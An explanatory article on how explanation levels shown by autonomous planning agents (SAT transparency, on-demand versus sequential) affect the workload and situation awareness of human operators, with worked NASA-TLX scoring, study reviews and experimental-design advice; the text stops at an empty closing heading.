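# How interactive explanations affect the workload of people who monitor autonomous systems

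## Monitoring an autonomous agent through its explanations

An interactive explanation is an account of what an autonomous system is doing and why, which a person can open, page through or question while the system runs. These explanations help people who supervise drones, robots or planning software decide when to accept the system's proposals and when to step in, but reading them takes time and attention away from monitoring. Much of the research on this trade-off is in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and a good deal of it comes from military projects that want one person to supervise many vehicles.

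Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017) observed in a NASA report, *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, that a single vehicle such as the Predator drone typically needed several operators. An international team developed a research system called AIM to show that one operator could supervise more than a dozen vehicles of different types. Steven Wark and colleagues describe AIM in the workshop collection of Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018), *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*. They warn that a change in one piece of information can alter the display, the limits on the vehicles and the available tasks, and that the operator then struggles to work out which change caused which.

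In an experiment from the same workshop collection, later published in a journal as *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), an operator guards a stretch of coast and an offshore gas platform with a handful of unmanned aircraft and boats. The operator works with a planning agent. An agent here is whatever autonomous system the operator monitors, in this case a program that assigns vehicles to tasks. An alert might report, to give an invented example, that an unidentified boat is heading for the platform. The agent then puts two plans on the screen. Plan A sends an aerial drone and an unmanned surface vessel, while Plan B sends a different drone on its own. The operator must pick the better plan for the mission or reject both, while further alerts keep arriving. Vered, Howe and colleagues note that operators often make too little use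 of such agents because they do not trust them.

### Demand, workload and awareness

Task demand is what a job requires of anyone who does it, including what they must read and decide, and how much time they have. For the operator on the coast, this means comparing two plans, watching several vehicles and dealing with a stream of alerts in the roughly 15 minutes before the boat reaches the platform.

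In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) adopt Parasuraman and colleagues' definition of mental workload as the relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. Workload therefore depends on the person as well as the task. Hooey and colleagues trace it to four sources: the environment, the task, the equipment and the operator, whose proficiency and individual differences both matter.

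Two operators comparing the same two plans can have different workloads. One has worked this coast for years, knows roughly how long each drone can stay in the air, and sees at a glance that Plan B is short of fuel. The other started last week and has to look up every vehicle. The task's demand is identical, including the time available, but the newcomer's workload is higher because the comparison uses up most of the newcomer's available attention. At the end of a night shift, the experienced operator might find the comparison just as hard.

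Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles approached. Hazards could come from eight positions on the ground and from fourteen in the air, at three altitudes. Participants reported more workload for the drone on a questionnaire. In each of the six conditions, people who rated the situation as more demanding also tended to report more workload, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.90. At a correlation of 0.55, people who rate the demand alike can still differ considerably in workload, though some of that difference is probably noise in the ratings.

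The other measure is situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition, the most widely used, has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. On the coast, the operator perceives a boat on the map, understands that its course leads to the platform and expects it there in about fifteen minutes. Sanneman and Shah point out that awareness of what the AI is doing is only part of situation awareness. For example, an operator could follow the planner's reasoning perfectly and still miss a second boat.

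The paper *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* argued that acquiring and keeping situational awareness takes attention and inference, and that this effort is an integral part of the crew's workload. A low workload score can therefore be a bad sign, since an operator who has not noticed a second boat has less to do than one who has. Hooey and colleagues add that long stretches with too little to do can make operators complacent, and that nobody has found an objective way to distinguish a healthy workload from one that is too high or too low. Simply minimising workload is therefore the wrong goal for a designer.

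Christopher Wickens's multiple resource model, which Sanneman and Shah recommend to designers, divides mental resources into separate pools according to the sense that takes in the information, the form in which the brain encodes it, the stage of processing and the kind of response. Two tasks that draw on different pools should interfere with each other less than two that draw on the same one. The operator on the coast is already watching the map, so a text panel competes directly with the monitoring task. A spoken explanation would leave the eyes free, but it could overlap with radio traffic.

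Wang and colleagues tested something close to this with a vest that vibrated to signal the direction of each hazard. Participants had better overall awareness with the vest, with or without the visual displays, than with the displays alone, and their reported workload did not reliably change. This fits Wickens's model, but it is weak evidence that the vest improved awareness without adding workload. The researchers put the power of the workload comparison at 0.39, which means it had roughly a two-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed. A vibration that marks a direction is also far simpler than an explanation of a plan.

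### How an explanation can add work or remove it

Explanations add information to the operator's display. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, expected workload to rise with the amount of information displayed, because the operator has more to read and process. They also expected the agent to offset part of the rise by doing some of the complex calculation itself, such as working out how likely a plan is to succeed.

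The case shows both effects. To judge Plan B without help, the operator has to look up the drone's fuel, its distance from the platform and the wind, then estimate whether it can stay there until the boat arrives. One line stating that the drone must leave after ten minutes would replace all of that work. Hooey and colleagues divide mental workload into perceptual load (detecting and identifying things), processing load (understanding them and deciding) and response load (choosing and carrying out an action). In those terms, the line about the drone adds a little perceptual load and removes a larger amount of processing load.

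Whether the line saves operators time depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose the line takes eight seconds to read and the estimate takes thirty seconds to make by hand. An operator who would have made the estimate saves twenty-two seconds, while one who would have accepted the plan on sight spends eight seconds more. Those eight seconds may be worthwhile, since the operator could catch a bad plan, but they still add to the workload. A designer cannot tell from the screen layout which kind of operator will use it.

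The form of an explanation also affects workload. Chen and colleagues advise against relying on drill-down menus for vehicle data, because operators must remember the figures after leaving the menu. They prefer to use the size of each vehicle's icon to show how well the vehicle suits the plan. Sanneman and Shah distinguish the load of a single message from the load of all the messages that arrive over a period. A designer can keep each message short and still overload the operator by sending one with every alert.

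These considerations predict opposite effects, theory does not show which is stronger, and the experiments disagree. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, a 2018 update by Chen's group of their work, cites one experiment in which a more transparent display raised workload and slowed decisions, and another in which it did neither. Anyone who adds an explanation to a monitoring task therefore has to measure its effect in that task.

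### Levels of explanation

Transparency, in this literature, is how much of an agent's perception, reasoning and predictions its display makes visible to the operator. To say how much, researchers divide the information into levels. The best-known division is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in their 2014 report:

- Level 1 covers the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
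- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions, including the constraints that the agent took into account.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The three levels of transparency deliberately resemble Endsley's three levels of awareness, but Chen and colleagues do not require them to build on one another. In Endsley's account, understanding depends on perception, and projection depends on both. The difference matters for workload because an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, and can skip the reasoning. The 2018 update accordingly describes the levels of transparency as independent. If they are, a designer can leave one out to save reading time without making the others useless.

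Chen and colleagues want SAT to match operators' trust to the agent's reliability rather than simply increase that trust, so that operators accept its good plans and override its bad ones. On the coast, operators should sometimes reject both plans, so a display that made them accept more plans, good and bad alike, would not necessarily be better.

The experiment behind the case used the Endsley-based Transparency Model, which is closely related to SAT and which Madumal and colleagues describe in their short paper. It has four levels because it counts a recommendation without an explanation as a separate level. The table gives a sample message for each level and the nearest SAT level.

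| Endsley-based level | Sample message to the operator | Nearest SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no explanation | "Recommended: Plan A, drone 2 and surface vessel 5 to the platform. Alternative: Plan B, drone 4 alone." | 1 (proposed action) |
| 1: perceived input | "Unidentified boat 9 km east of the platform, heading for it at 20 knots. Drone 2: 12 km away, fuel 70%. Vessel 5: 6 km away, fuel 100%. Drone 4: 5 km away, fuel 40%. Wind from the west, report 50 minutes old." | 1 (current state) |
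| 2: reasoning | "Drone 4 is nearest, but it would fly home against the wind and so has little fuel to spare for waiting. Drone 2 can wait, and vessel 5 can hail the boat." | 2 |
| 3: projection | "Boat arrives in about 15 minutes. Plan A: both vehicles at the platform in 7 minutes, 80–90% chance of identifying the boat in time. Plan B: drone there in 3 minutes, must leave 10 minutes later, 50–70% chance. Stronger wind would shorten its stay." | 3 |

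SAT's first level includes both the agent's plan and its view of the state of the world, whereas the Endsley-based model separates them. The separation is useful in experiments because it provides a baseline in which operators see only a recommendation. But because the schemes differ, participants in two studies of "level 1" may have seen different information.

Each message helps with a different kind of mistake. Suppose the operator has just heard by radio that the boat is the platform's own supply vessel. The perceived input lists the boat as unidentified, so the operator can see the error and reject both plans without reading further. The 2018 update makes a similar point about reasoning: people often have information that the agent lacks, and once they can see which constraints went into a plan, they can tell the agent to ignore one that does not matter. The projection is the quickest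 guide when the inputs are correct, but it is also the hardest message to check. Here it depends on a weather report that is nearly an hour old, and the report's age appears only in the perceived input, two levels down.

The ranges in the last message follow advice from Chen and colleagues. They found the research on displaying uncertainty far from clear, but concluded that single numerical probabilities confuse people and that designers should consider ranges instead. For military tasks, they also recommend giving the chance of success, because people decide differently when the same odds appear as a chance of failure.

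Sanneman and Shah's later framework, SAFE-AI, keeps the three-part division and applies it to AI systems generally, including classifiers that make no plans. Level 1 covers what a system did or decided, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what it will do next or would do if something changed. Sanneman and Shah move the agent's goals from level 1 to level 2 because, they argue, a goal helps to explain an action. They also add counterfactuals to level 3, such as "With 15% more fuel in drone 4, Plan B would rank first." The information each person gets depends on their task. In their example, an engineer looks after a planetary rover's health and a scientist looks after its experiments, and each gets only the part of each level that the job requires.

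None of these schemes specifies how the operator moves from one level to the next. A sequential explanation requires the operator to review its levels in the same order for every decision. An on-demand explanation, which Vered and colleagues call demand-driven transparency, lets the operator choose which levels to open and in what order. With the boat a quarter of an hour away, an operator who wants only the projection would have to page through the inputs and the reasoning first in a sequential display, but could open it immediately in an on-demand one.

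## Measuring the workload that an explanation adds

Researchers usually rely on operators' own ratings to find out whether a sequential explanation makes the job feel harder than an on-demand one. The standard tool is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate a task they have just finished. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

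### Scoring the NASA-TLX

The manual that NASA distributes with the questionnaire separates ratings, which record how much of each kind of load the operator felt, from weights, which record how much each kind mattered in that task. The procedure has five steps:

1. The operator does the task, for example ten minutes of handling alerts on the coast.
2. The operator marks a point on each of six lines, which have 20 intervals and run from 0 to 100. The lines stand for mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration.
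3. For a weighted score, the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scale names and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload.
4. The researcher counts how often the operator picked each scale. That count, from 0 to 5, is the scale's weight, and the six weights add up to 15.
5. The researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15. For a raw score, the researcher ignores the weights and takes the plain average of the six ratings.

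The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high number means that operators think they did badly. According to NASA's instructions, this order has confused some people. *Just Like This*, a study of a graphics interface, labels the two ends "perfect" and "failed", which probably reduces the confusion.

Here is an invented set of answers from one operator on the coast:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
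|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 55 | 3 | 165 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 65 | 4 | 260 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 270 | 15 | 875 |

The raw score is 270 / 6 = 45 and the weighted score is 875 / 15 = 58.3. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, found a similar gap in real answers, where the same ratings from seven people gave 51.81 raw and 65.29 weighted. Some researchers instead report the sum of the six ratings, which would be 270 in the first example. Anyone who compares scores from two papers therefore has to check how each team calculated them.

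The questionnaire weights its scales because people mean different things by workload. Hart (2006), who helped to create it, credits the weights in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* with making the score more sensitive and reducing the differences between raters. But her survey of the literature gives them little support. In 29 studies that compared the weighted and raw scores, the raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes equally so. *Weight watchers* points out that an operator who answers all 15 pairs consistently has to give the top scale a third of the total weight, and cannot declare two scales equally important. In the table, mental demand gets 5 of the 15 points even if the operator considered it only slightly more important than effort.

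Weighting also takes time. In Pahr and Di Bartolomeo's online survey, the full questionnaire took a median of 156 seconds and the raw, unweighted version took 81. People also found the full version more frustrating. Only 17 people completed those two versions, so the figures are rough. The extra time matters less in a long experiment, because operators choose their weights only once for each type of task.

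The raw score is probably the better default for comparing explanations. A designer who does use weights should apply the same set to the displays with and without the explanation. Otherwise, if the operator's ratings stay as they are in the table but the operator swaps the weights of mental and temporal demand after using an explanation, the score falls from 58.3 to 56.3. NASA's manual permits a single set for different versions of a task and reports that collecting separate sets made the score only slightly more sensitive.

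Both the raw and the weighted NASA-TLX totals are poor at detecting a rise in mental demand, the change that an explanation is most likely to cause. Suppose a new panel of text raises mental demand from 70 to 82 and affects nothing else. The raw score rises only from 45 to 47, and the weighted score rises by 4 points. If the panel also lowers frustration by 12 points, the raw score stays at 45. A researcher who published only that average would report no effect, even though the panel made people think considerably harder. Hart and Staveland noted in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, which introduced the scale, that the size of a single workload number does not show where the load came from. Researchers should therefore report all six subscales beside the total.

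Pahr and Di Bartolomeo object that testing the six TLX subscales separately complicates the statistics. With six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26%. The actual risk is somewhat lower because the subscales tend to rise and fall together. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by six, to about 0.8%, which makes real effects harder to detect. A simpler solution is to choose one or two subscales before the experiment. For text that operators read under time pressure, mental and temporal demand are the obvious choices.

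Designers can also ask an extra question, as long as they keep it out of the average. *Just Like This* (2026) added a separate rating of arm and hand tiredness because two of its three conditions required sustained use of the hands. Designers could similarly ask how hard the explanation was to read.

### Evidence that the ratings follow workload

No instrument can measure a task's actual workload, so Hart and Staveland had nothing to check their ratings against. The original NASA report tested the questionnaire's validity. But according to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a university catalogue of questionnaires, the report gave no measure of reliability and did not test whether the six scales measure one thing or several. Later researchers have mostly tested the questionnaire indirectly, by changing something that ought to affect workload and seeing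 whether the scores change too.

A large test of this kind involved hospital staff, who also monitor displays and have to notice when something goes wrong. In *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) pooled 1,160 questionnaires from four computer-based studies. About 130 doctors and nurses from three hospitals in Switzerland and Germany looked at vital signs or blood-clotting results, in some trials for as little as three seconds, and then had to recall or diagnose the patient's condition. They used either a conventional monitor or one of two new displays, which were an animated patient whose colours, shape and movements represented the vital signs and an animated blood clot. The statistical models accounted for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between the four studies.

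Most results matched the researchers' predictions. Distracting people with simple arithmetic raised the total workload score and every subscale score. Staff physicians scored about 8 points lower than residents, people who got the answer right scored lower than people who got it wrong, and men and women did not differ reliably. The new displays lowered the total by 14.4 points (95% confidence interval 12.7 to 16.1), with subscale reductions ranging from 10.5 points for temporal demand to 18.3 for self-rated performance. Monitoring six patients on one screen raised mental demand and effort but had no detectable effect on temporal demand or frustration.

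The arithmetic result is the most convincing, because few people would dispute that doing sums adds work. The result for the displays is weaker evidence, because Said and colleagues invented and patented both displays, assumed beforehand that they would reduce workload, and then treated the reduction as support for the questionnaire. Confident people also gave lower ratings on every subscale, so the questionnaire may partly measure how well people think they did. The researchers say that a true validation would compare the scores with physical signs of stress such as heart rate and pupil size, which they did not record.

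They also dropped physical demand, because the tasks needed no physical effort. That is sensible, but it changes the scale. The operator in the table would score 52 on the remaining five ratings instead of 45 on all six, so designers can't directly compare scores from the two versions.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, Hardy and Hinkin (2022) had 32 adults with HIV use a joystick to keep a drifting target inside a box. Participants did this task by itself, then while also watching gauges, and then while managing fuel tanks as well. Their overall raw workload scores rose from 54.3 to 60.6 and then to 65.9. Their tracking errors more than doubled, but their ratings of their own performance barely changed (45.8, 46.9 and 46.6). People with HIV can have cognitive symptoms, and Hardy and Hinkin discuss whether reduced insight played a part, so other groups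 might notice the decline better. Even so, the performance subscale is not a substitute for measuring performance.

### Measuring the work as it happens

Operators rate their workload from memory after the task. Hart and Staveland note that each moment's experience replaces the last, and that only the most recent information is directly available to report. NASA's manual suggests replaying a recording of the session and pausing after each segment for a rating. In two simulations, ratings that people gave this way agreed closely with those they gave during the task. Hooey and colleagues warn that moving between quiet and busy periods can produce short bursts of workload. A single rating at the end of an hour averages over these bursts, which is why rating each segment matters. To study the seconds in which an operator reads an explanation more closely, researchers measure behaviour and eye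 activity.

One common method is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button at each tone. If operators respond more slowly while an explanation is open, they presumably have less capacity to spare. But Kuo and colleagues point out that the extra task can itself increase the workload of the main one. Hardy and Hinkin told their participants to put tracking first, yet the participants still tracked much worse when they took on other tasks.

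The choice of signal also affects what response times measure. In Wickens's model of separate mental resources, a tone competes little with reading, so an operator who is reading and neglecting the map could still respond quickly to tones. A small light at the edge of the map would reveal the neglect, but an operator reading the text panel may not see it. A slow response would then show where the operator was looking rather than how hard they were thinking, though gaze may be more important to know about in a monitoring job.

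Review time is the time an operator spends choosing, reading and interpreting an explanation. It is the easiest measure to collect because software can log when a panel opens and closes, but the log only approximates review time. An operator may leave a panel open while watching the map, or close it and keep thinking about the explanation. In a sequential display, an operator may click through two levels in two seconds without reading either.

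Reading an explanation can replace slower work, such as estimating a drone's endurance by hand, so even an accurate review time can overstate the workload the explanation adds. Researchers therefore also need to measure the total decision time and record whether the decisions were right.

An eye tracker can show which line the operator looked at and for how long. A fixation is the moment, often about a quarter of a second, when the eyes rest on one spot between jumps. Long fixations can mean overload, because people tend to look longer at things they struggle to understand, but they can also mean useful reading. An operator who dwells on the line about drone 4's fuel may be confused, or may be working out that the drone cannot wait for the boat. The eye data look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to check what happened next. If the people who dwelt on that line were also the ones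 who caught a fuel error, the long look was probably useful reading.

Pupils widen when people think hard, so pupil size can measure workload continuously without questions or button presses. But pupils respond much more strongly to light than to thought. If a bright white text panel appears on a dark map, the operator's pupils shrink, and reading can appear to have taken no effort. Researchers can reduce this problem by showing a blank panel of equal brightness in the comparison condition. Stress and excitement also widen the pupils, and their effects are harder to control. Kuo and colleagues report no consensus on which bodily signal most reliably indicates workload, and add that many laboratories lack the equipment.

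### Isolating the explanation's share

A TLX score of 58 in the coastal task combines the workload from the alerts, the vehicles, the time pressure and the explanation. To measure how much the explanation adds, researchers need to have the same operators do the same task with and without it.

If only the explanation reveals that the weather report is 50 minutes old, an experiment that tests operators with and without the explanation compares two amounts of information rather than two ways of presenting it. A fairer baseline would let operators look up the same facts in the ordinary vehicle and weather displays. The alerts also have to differ between conditions, because people remember them. Experimenters usually write matched sets of alerts and rotate them between conditions, so that no display always gets the easy set.

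The order in which people do tasks can affect their workload scores. In the hospital data, scores were 5.9 points lower in the second half of a session than in the first. If every operator worked first without the explanation and then with it, practice alone could hide a real increase of about six points. Hardy and Hinkin's participants all did the single task first and the triple task last, so practice and fatigue may have distorted the rise in their scores. Hart adds that people rate a task partly by comparing it with the one they did just before.

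Researchers balance the order in which operators experience the conditions. A comparison of no explanation, a sequential one and an on-demand one has six possible orders, and equal numbers of operators should follow each. Kuo and colleagues did this with their own three conditions, choosing group sizes that were multiples of six. Even with balanced orders, operators who have used an explanation may learn from it to check something, such as the fuel, and keep checking after the explanation is removed. Training every operator beforehand should help, and researchers can also compare only each operator's first condition.

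The agent must sometimes be wrong, and the researcher must know when. Suppose it makes 24 recommendations and the researcher has planted errors in six. An operator who accepts everything without reading gets 18 right, or 75%, probably with a low workload score. Reporting good plans accepted and bad plans rejected separately shows that this operator rejected none of the six. Planting errors at different levels, such as a misidentified boat in the inputs and a mistaken fuel constraint in the reasoning, also helps show which parts of an explanation people use. However, an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time may make operators more cautious than they would be in service. Fewer errors would be more realistic, but the experiment would then need many more alerts.

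An operator's performance can stay steady while their awareness declines, so the experiment should measure awareness directly. The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher freezes the simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blanks the screens and asks questions whose answers the simulator has recorded. In a coastal simulation, the researcher might ask where the second boat is, which vehicle has the least fuel for its task, and where the first boat will be in five minutes. These questions test perception, understanding and projection, respectively.

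Some questions should cover things the explanation leaves out. An operator who has just read about drone 4 will do well on questions about drone 4, so any drop in performance caused by reading is more likely to show up in questions about the rest of the map. Freezing the task to ask questions interrupts the work and makes operators rely on memory, so it is safer to collect TLX ratings in separate blocks without freezes.

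The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, avoids the interruption by having operators rate themselves afterwards. In the short form they rate their understanding, the demands on their attention and the supply of attention they had available, and the score is:

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

Operators cannot rate what they have failed to notice, so one who never saw a second boat may still report excellent awareness. The SART score also depends partly on workload, because it is calculated as understanding minus demand plus supply. Suppose an operator using seven-point scales rates understanding 5, demand 4 and supply 5, for a score of 6. If an explanation raises understanding to 6 and demand to 5, the score is still 6, although the operator understands more and has more to attend to. When a study reports that SART and TLX scores move in opposite directions, part of that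 relationship may arise because the SART formula subtracts demand.

Researchers cannot infer operators' awareness from their workload scores. Among the 550 studies Hart surveyed, some of those that measured both found a positive correlation, some a negative one and some none. An explanation that raises mental demand may still be worthwhile if operators also catch more planted errors. If operators lose track of other boats while their TLX score stays level, the explanation has a drawback that does not show up in the score.

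### When the scores do not differ significantly

Researchers often report that an explanation had no significant effect on workload, which readers easily mistake for evidence that it added none. Suppose 24 operators work with and without an explanation, and their raw TLX scores average 3 points higher with it. If the standard deviation of each operator's difference between the two conditions is 15 points, the standard error is 15 / √24, or about 3.1, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3.3 to 9.3. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes an increase of 9 points.

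The interval also includes an increase of 9 points. Hardy and Hinkin's participants reported an increase of only about 6 points when they took on a second task of watching gauges. The invented study's result is therefore compatible with no increase in workload and with a large one. The vibrating-vest experiment had low statistical power, so its result is similarly uncertain. Reviewers who count results across experiments, as one team did for 17 studies of transparency, may miss real effects if they treat each non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

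A designer who wants to know whether an explanation changes workload by too little to matter can use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, the researcher sets a margin, meaning the largest difference that would not matter in practice. If the margin is 5 points, the researcher tests the claim that the explanation adds at least 5 points and the claim that it removes at least 5. A researcher who can reject both at the 5% level can conclude that any difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and 5.

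In the example, the 90% interval runs from about −2.2 to 8.2, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If 150 operators had produced an average increase of 1 point with the same spread, the interval would run from about −1 to 3, and the study would show equivalence. A designer who worries only about added work needs only the first of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test.

The margin needs a defence. Five points sounds small on a scale of 100, but it is close to the cost of that entire gauge-watching task, so 3 points might be easier to justify. The stricter margin is expensive:

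- With a margin of 5, a study needs about 80 operators who each work under both conditions. That gives it an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference is zero.
- With a margin of 3, it needs about 215.
- If each operator works under only one condition, even the 5-point margin takes about 220 operators per group.

These figures are based on an assumed standard deviation of 18 for the scores, within the range of 17 to 19 that Hardy and Hinkin found, and an assumed correlation of 0.65 between an operator's two scores. The correlation is a guess that a pilot study should check.

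Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the scores are similar, and the workload may still differ. Hart concedes that when TLX scores don't change, it is almost impossible to tell whether the TLX missed a real change in workload or there was none. Researchers can guard against this by including a condition that certainly adds work, such as a few extra vehicles or the arithmetic from the hospital studies. If the scores change in that condition but not when the explanation is added, it is much more credible that the explanation adds little or no work.

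### Forecasting scores with simulated users

Few projects can recruit 80 trained operators for each draft of a display. Kuo and colleagues tried a cheaper approach, using a language model to forecast the scores that people would give. They recruited 162 people online and assigned each to one of three tasks: writing an email from an attached document, buying items in a mock web shop, or questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. Each person did a plain version of the task, an inherently harder version, and a version that was as simple as the plain one but badly presented. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro then forecast the scores under four sets of instructions.

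The forecasts were best when the agent had instructions to imagine being a human user and carried out the task before rating it. Of the three tasks, the chatbot task had the highest correlation with people's average ratings, at 0.834. That figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers 54 averages that mix all six subscales, so an agent could achieve part of the correlation just by predicting that typing takes little physical effort.

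The table gives the overall scores for people and for this best method. Kuo and colleagues report sums of the six ratings, which are divided by six here to match the raw scores above.

| Task | People: plain | People: harder | People: badly presented | Forecast: plain | Forecast: harder | Forecast: badly presented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 48.0 | 52.9 | 51.4 | 9.5 | 15.4 | 18.6 |
| Web shop | 20.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 | 19.8 | 30.8 | 25.1 |
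| Chatbot | 46.1 | 57.5 | 52.4 | 17.0 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The forecasts for the email and chatbot tasks were far too low. Kuo and colleagues could bring them closer to the human scale with a linear correction, but the correction requires human scores.

A more serious failure is that the agents ranked the versions in the wrong order. In the web shop, people found bad presentation clearly worse than added difficulty, and the agents forecast the opposite. One likely reason is that the agents' comments never mentioned an annoyance in the badly presented version, where product names appeared only when the user hovered over a picture. The email forecasts were also reversed, although the difference between people's scores was small and not significant. All four sets of instructions produced both reversals, and the email reversal persisted when the researchers tried Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5. A linear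 correction with a positive slope cannot fix a reversed order. The agents' ranking matched that of 16 of the 54 people in the email task and 11 of the 54 in the shop.

Kuo and colleagues conclude that agents may be able to compare a design with a modified version of it, but may not reliably compare two different modifications. Agents may therefore be unreliable for choosing between a sequential and an on-demand explanation. The forecasts also have not been tested on monitoring, because none of the three tasks involved watching a changing situation while reading.

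The forecasts may still help weed out wordy drafts. In the badly presented version of the chatbot task, the chatbot restated each request, summarised every file it had just shown and kept inviting the user to continue. People's scores were about 6 points higher than with the plain version, and the forecast was about 5 points higher.

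## Deciding how many levels of explanation to show

On the coast, a designer could show the operator only a recommendation or add the perceived input, the reasoning and the projection. Each added level gives the operator more to read while the boat approaches. Researchers have compared sparse and fuller displays in a fair number of experiments, and most of those that measured workload did not find that fuller displays increased it.

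The main survey of these experiments is by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 studies, the oldest from 2014, that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system in a safety-critical field. Just over half were military, and the rest came from areas such as driving, aviation and nuclear power. Workload rose with transparency in two studies, and stayed the same or fell in the others that reported it. One study measured workload but didn't report the result.

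The results depended partly on the operator's job:

| Operator's job | Studies | Workload with more transparency | Performance with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the agent's proposals | 6 | No change in any study that measured it | More correct decisions in three studies; response times went both ways |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Lower in three studies, higher in one | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment |
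| Only monitor the agent | 6 | Longer fixations in one study, lower workload in one, otherwise no change | Hardly measured |

Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people who judge proposals or supervise agents, without adding workload. The evidence that it adds no workload is thin. Some of the studies reported so few statistics that the reviewers could not pool the results and had to compare them study by study. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Twelve of the studies (71%) used students or other non-experts. Four used people with relevant experience, but two of those studied car drivers. Of the other two, one studied nuclear control room operators and one studied airline pilots.

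All 17 studies also added information cumulatively. A typical experiment compared the plan alone, the plan with reasoning, and the plan with reasoning and projection. None tested the plan with projection but without reasoning, although the SAT model treats its levels as independent. The survey can therefore help a designer decide whether to add the next level, but not which level to leave out.

### Judging an agent's plans

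In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave participants a job much like the coastal operator's, directing a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, an agent recommended a Plan A and offered a backup Plan B. Before each mission, participants also received four intelligence messages, only two of which mattered.

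Each participant used three displays, with eight missions on each. The sparsest showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also showed what the agent was unsure about, for example how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. In three of the eight missions, Plan A was wrong because the agent lacked outside information, such as an update to the commander's intentions.

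The accuracy figures below come from Bhaskara's (2017) review for the Australian defence department, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables*. The rates for the sparsest display come from subtracting the gains she reports, and the last column combines five missions with a good Plan A and three with a bad one.

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Expected correct decisions out of 8 |
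|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertain projection | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Participants who saw only the plans did little better than a person who accepted Plan A every time, who would have got five out of eight. Seeing the reasoning helped participants accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding the third level made no reliable difference to acceptances, but it raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points. Knowing what the agent was unsure about apparently made people more willing to overrule it.

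Response time did not increase, and neither did workload, whether measured by questionnaire or objectively. This is possibly because participants had to compare the plans anyway, and the explanation gave them part of the comparison. The explanations were also easy to use because the supporting information was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants did not need to check whether the agent had misidentified a boat or misread a fuel gauge. Operators who have to verify an explanation as well as read it could have a higher workload than these participants.

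Mercado and colleagues had combined projection and uncertainty in a single step. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) separated them in a follow-up, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*. The study was part of IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project in which operators direct teams of unmanned vehicles by choosing from ready-made plans. Participants again defended a base, using two air, two land and two water vehicles, and the agent was again wrong in three missions out of eight. All three displays included the plans and the reasoning. One added projections, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and another added both projections and uncertainty.

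Participants made more correct acceptances and more correct rejections with the fullest display than with reasoning alone. Their workload ratings did not differ reliably, but this time they took longer to decide with the fullest display. They rated it the least usable of the three and preferred the version that showed projections without uncertainty. A designer who chose by user preference would therefore have passed over the display that produced the best decisions.

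The longer response times matter even though the workload ratings did not change, because people can work at the same intensity for longer and still give the same rating at the end of a block. On the coast, a few extra seconds per alert may be harmless when the boat is fifteen minutes away, but they add up if alerts arrive every half minute, and the operator is not watching the map during that time.

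### When one more detail makes decisions worse

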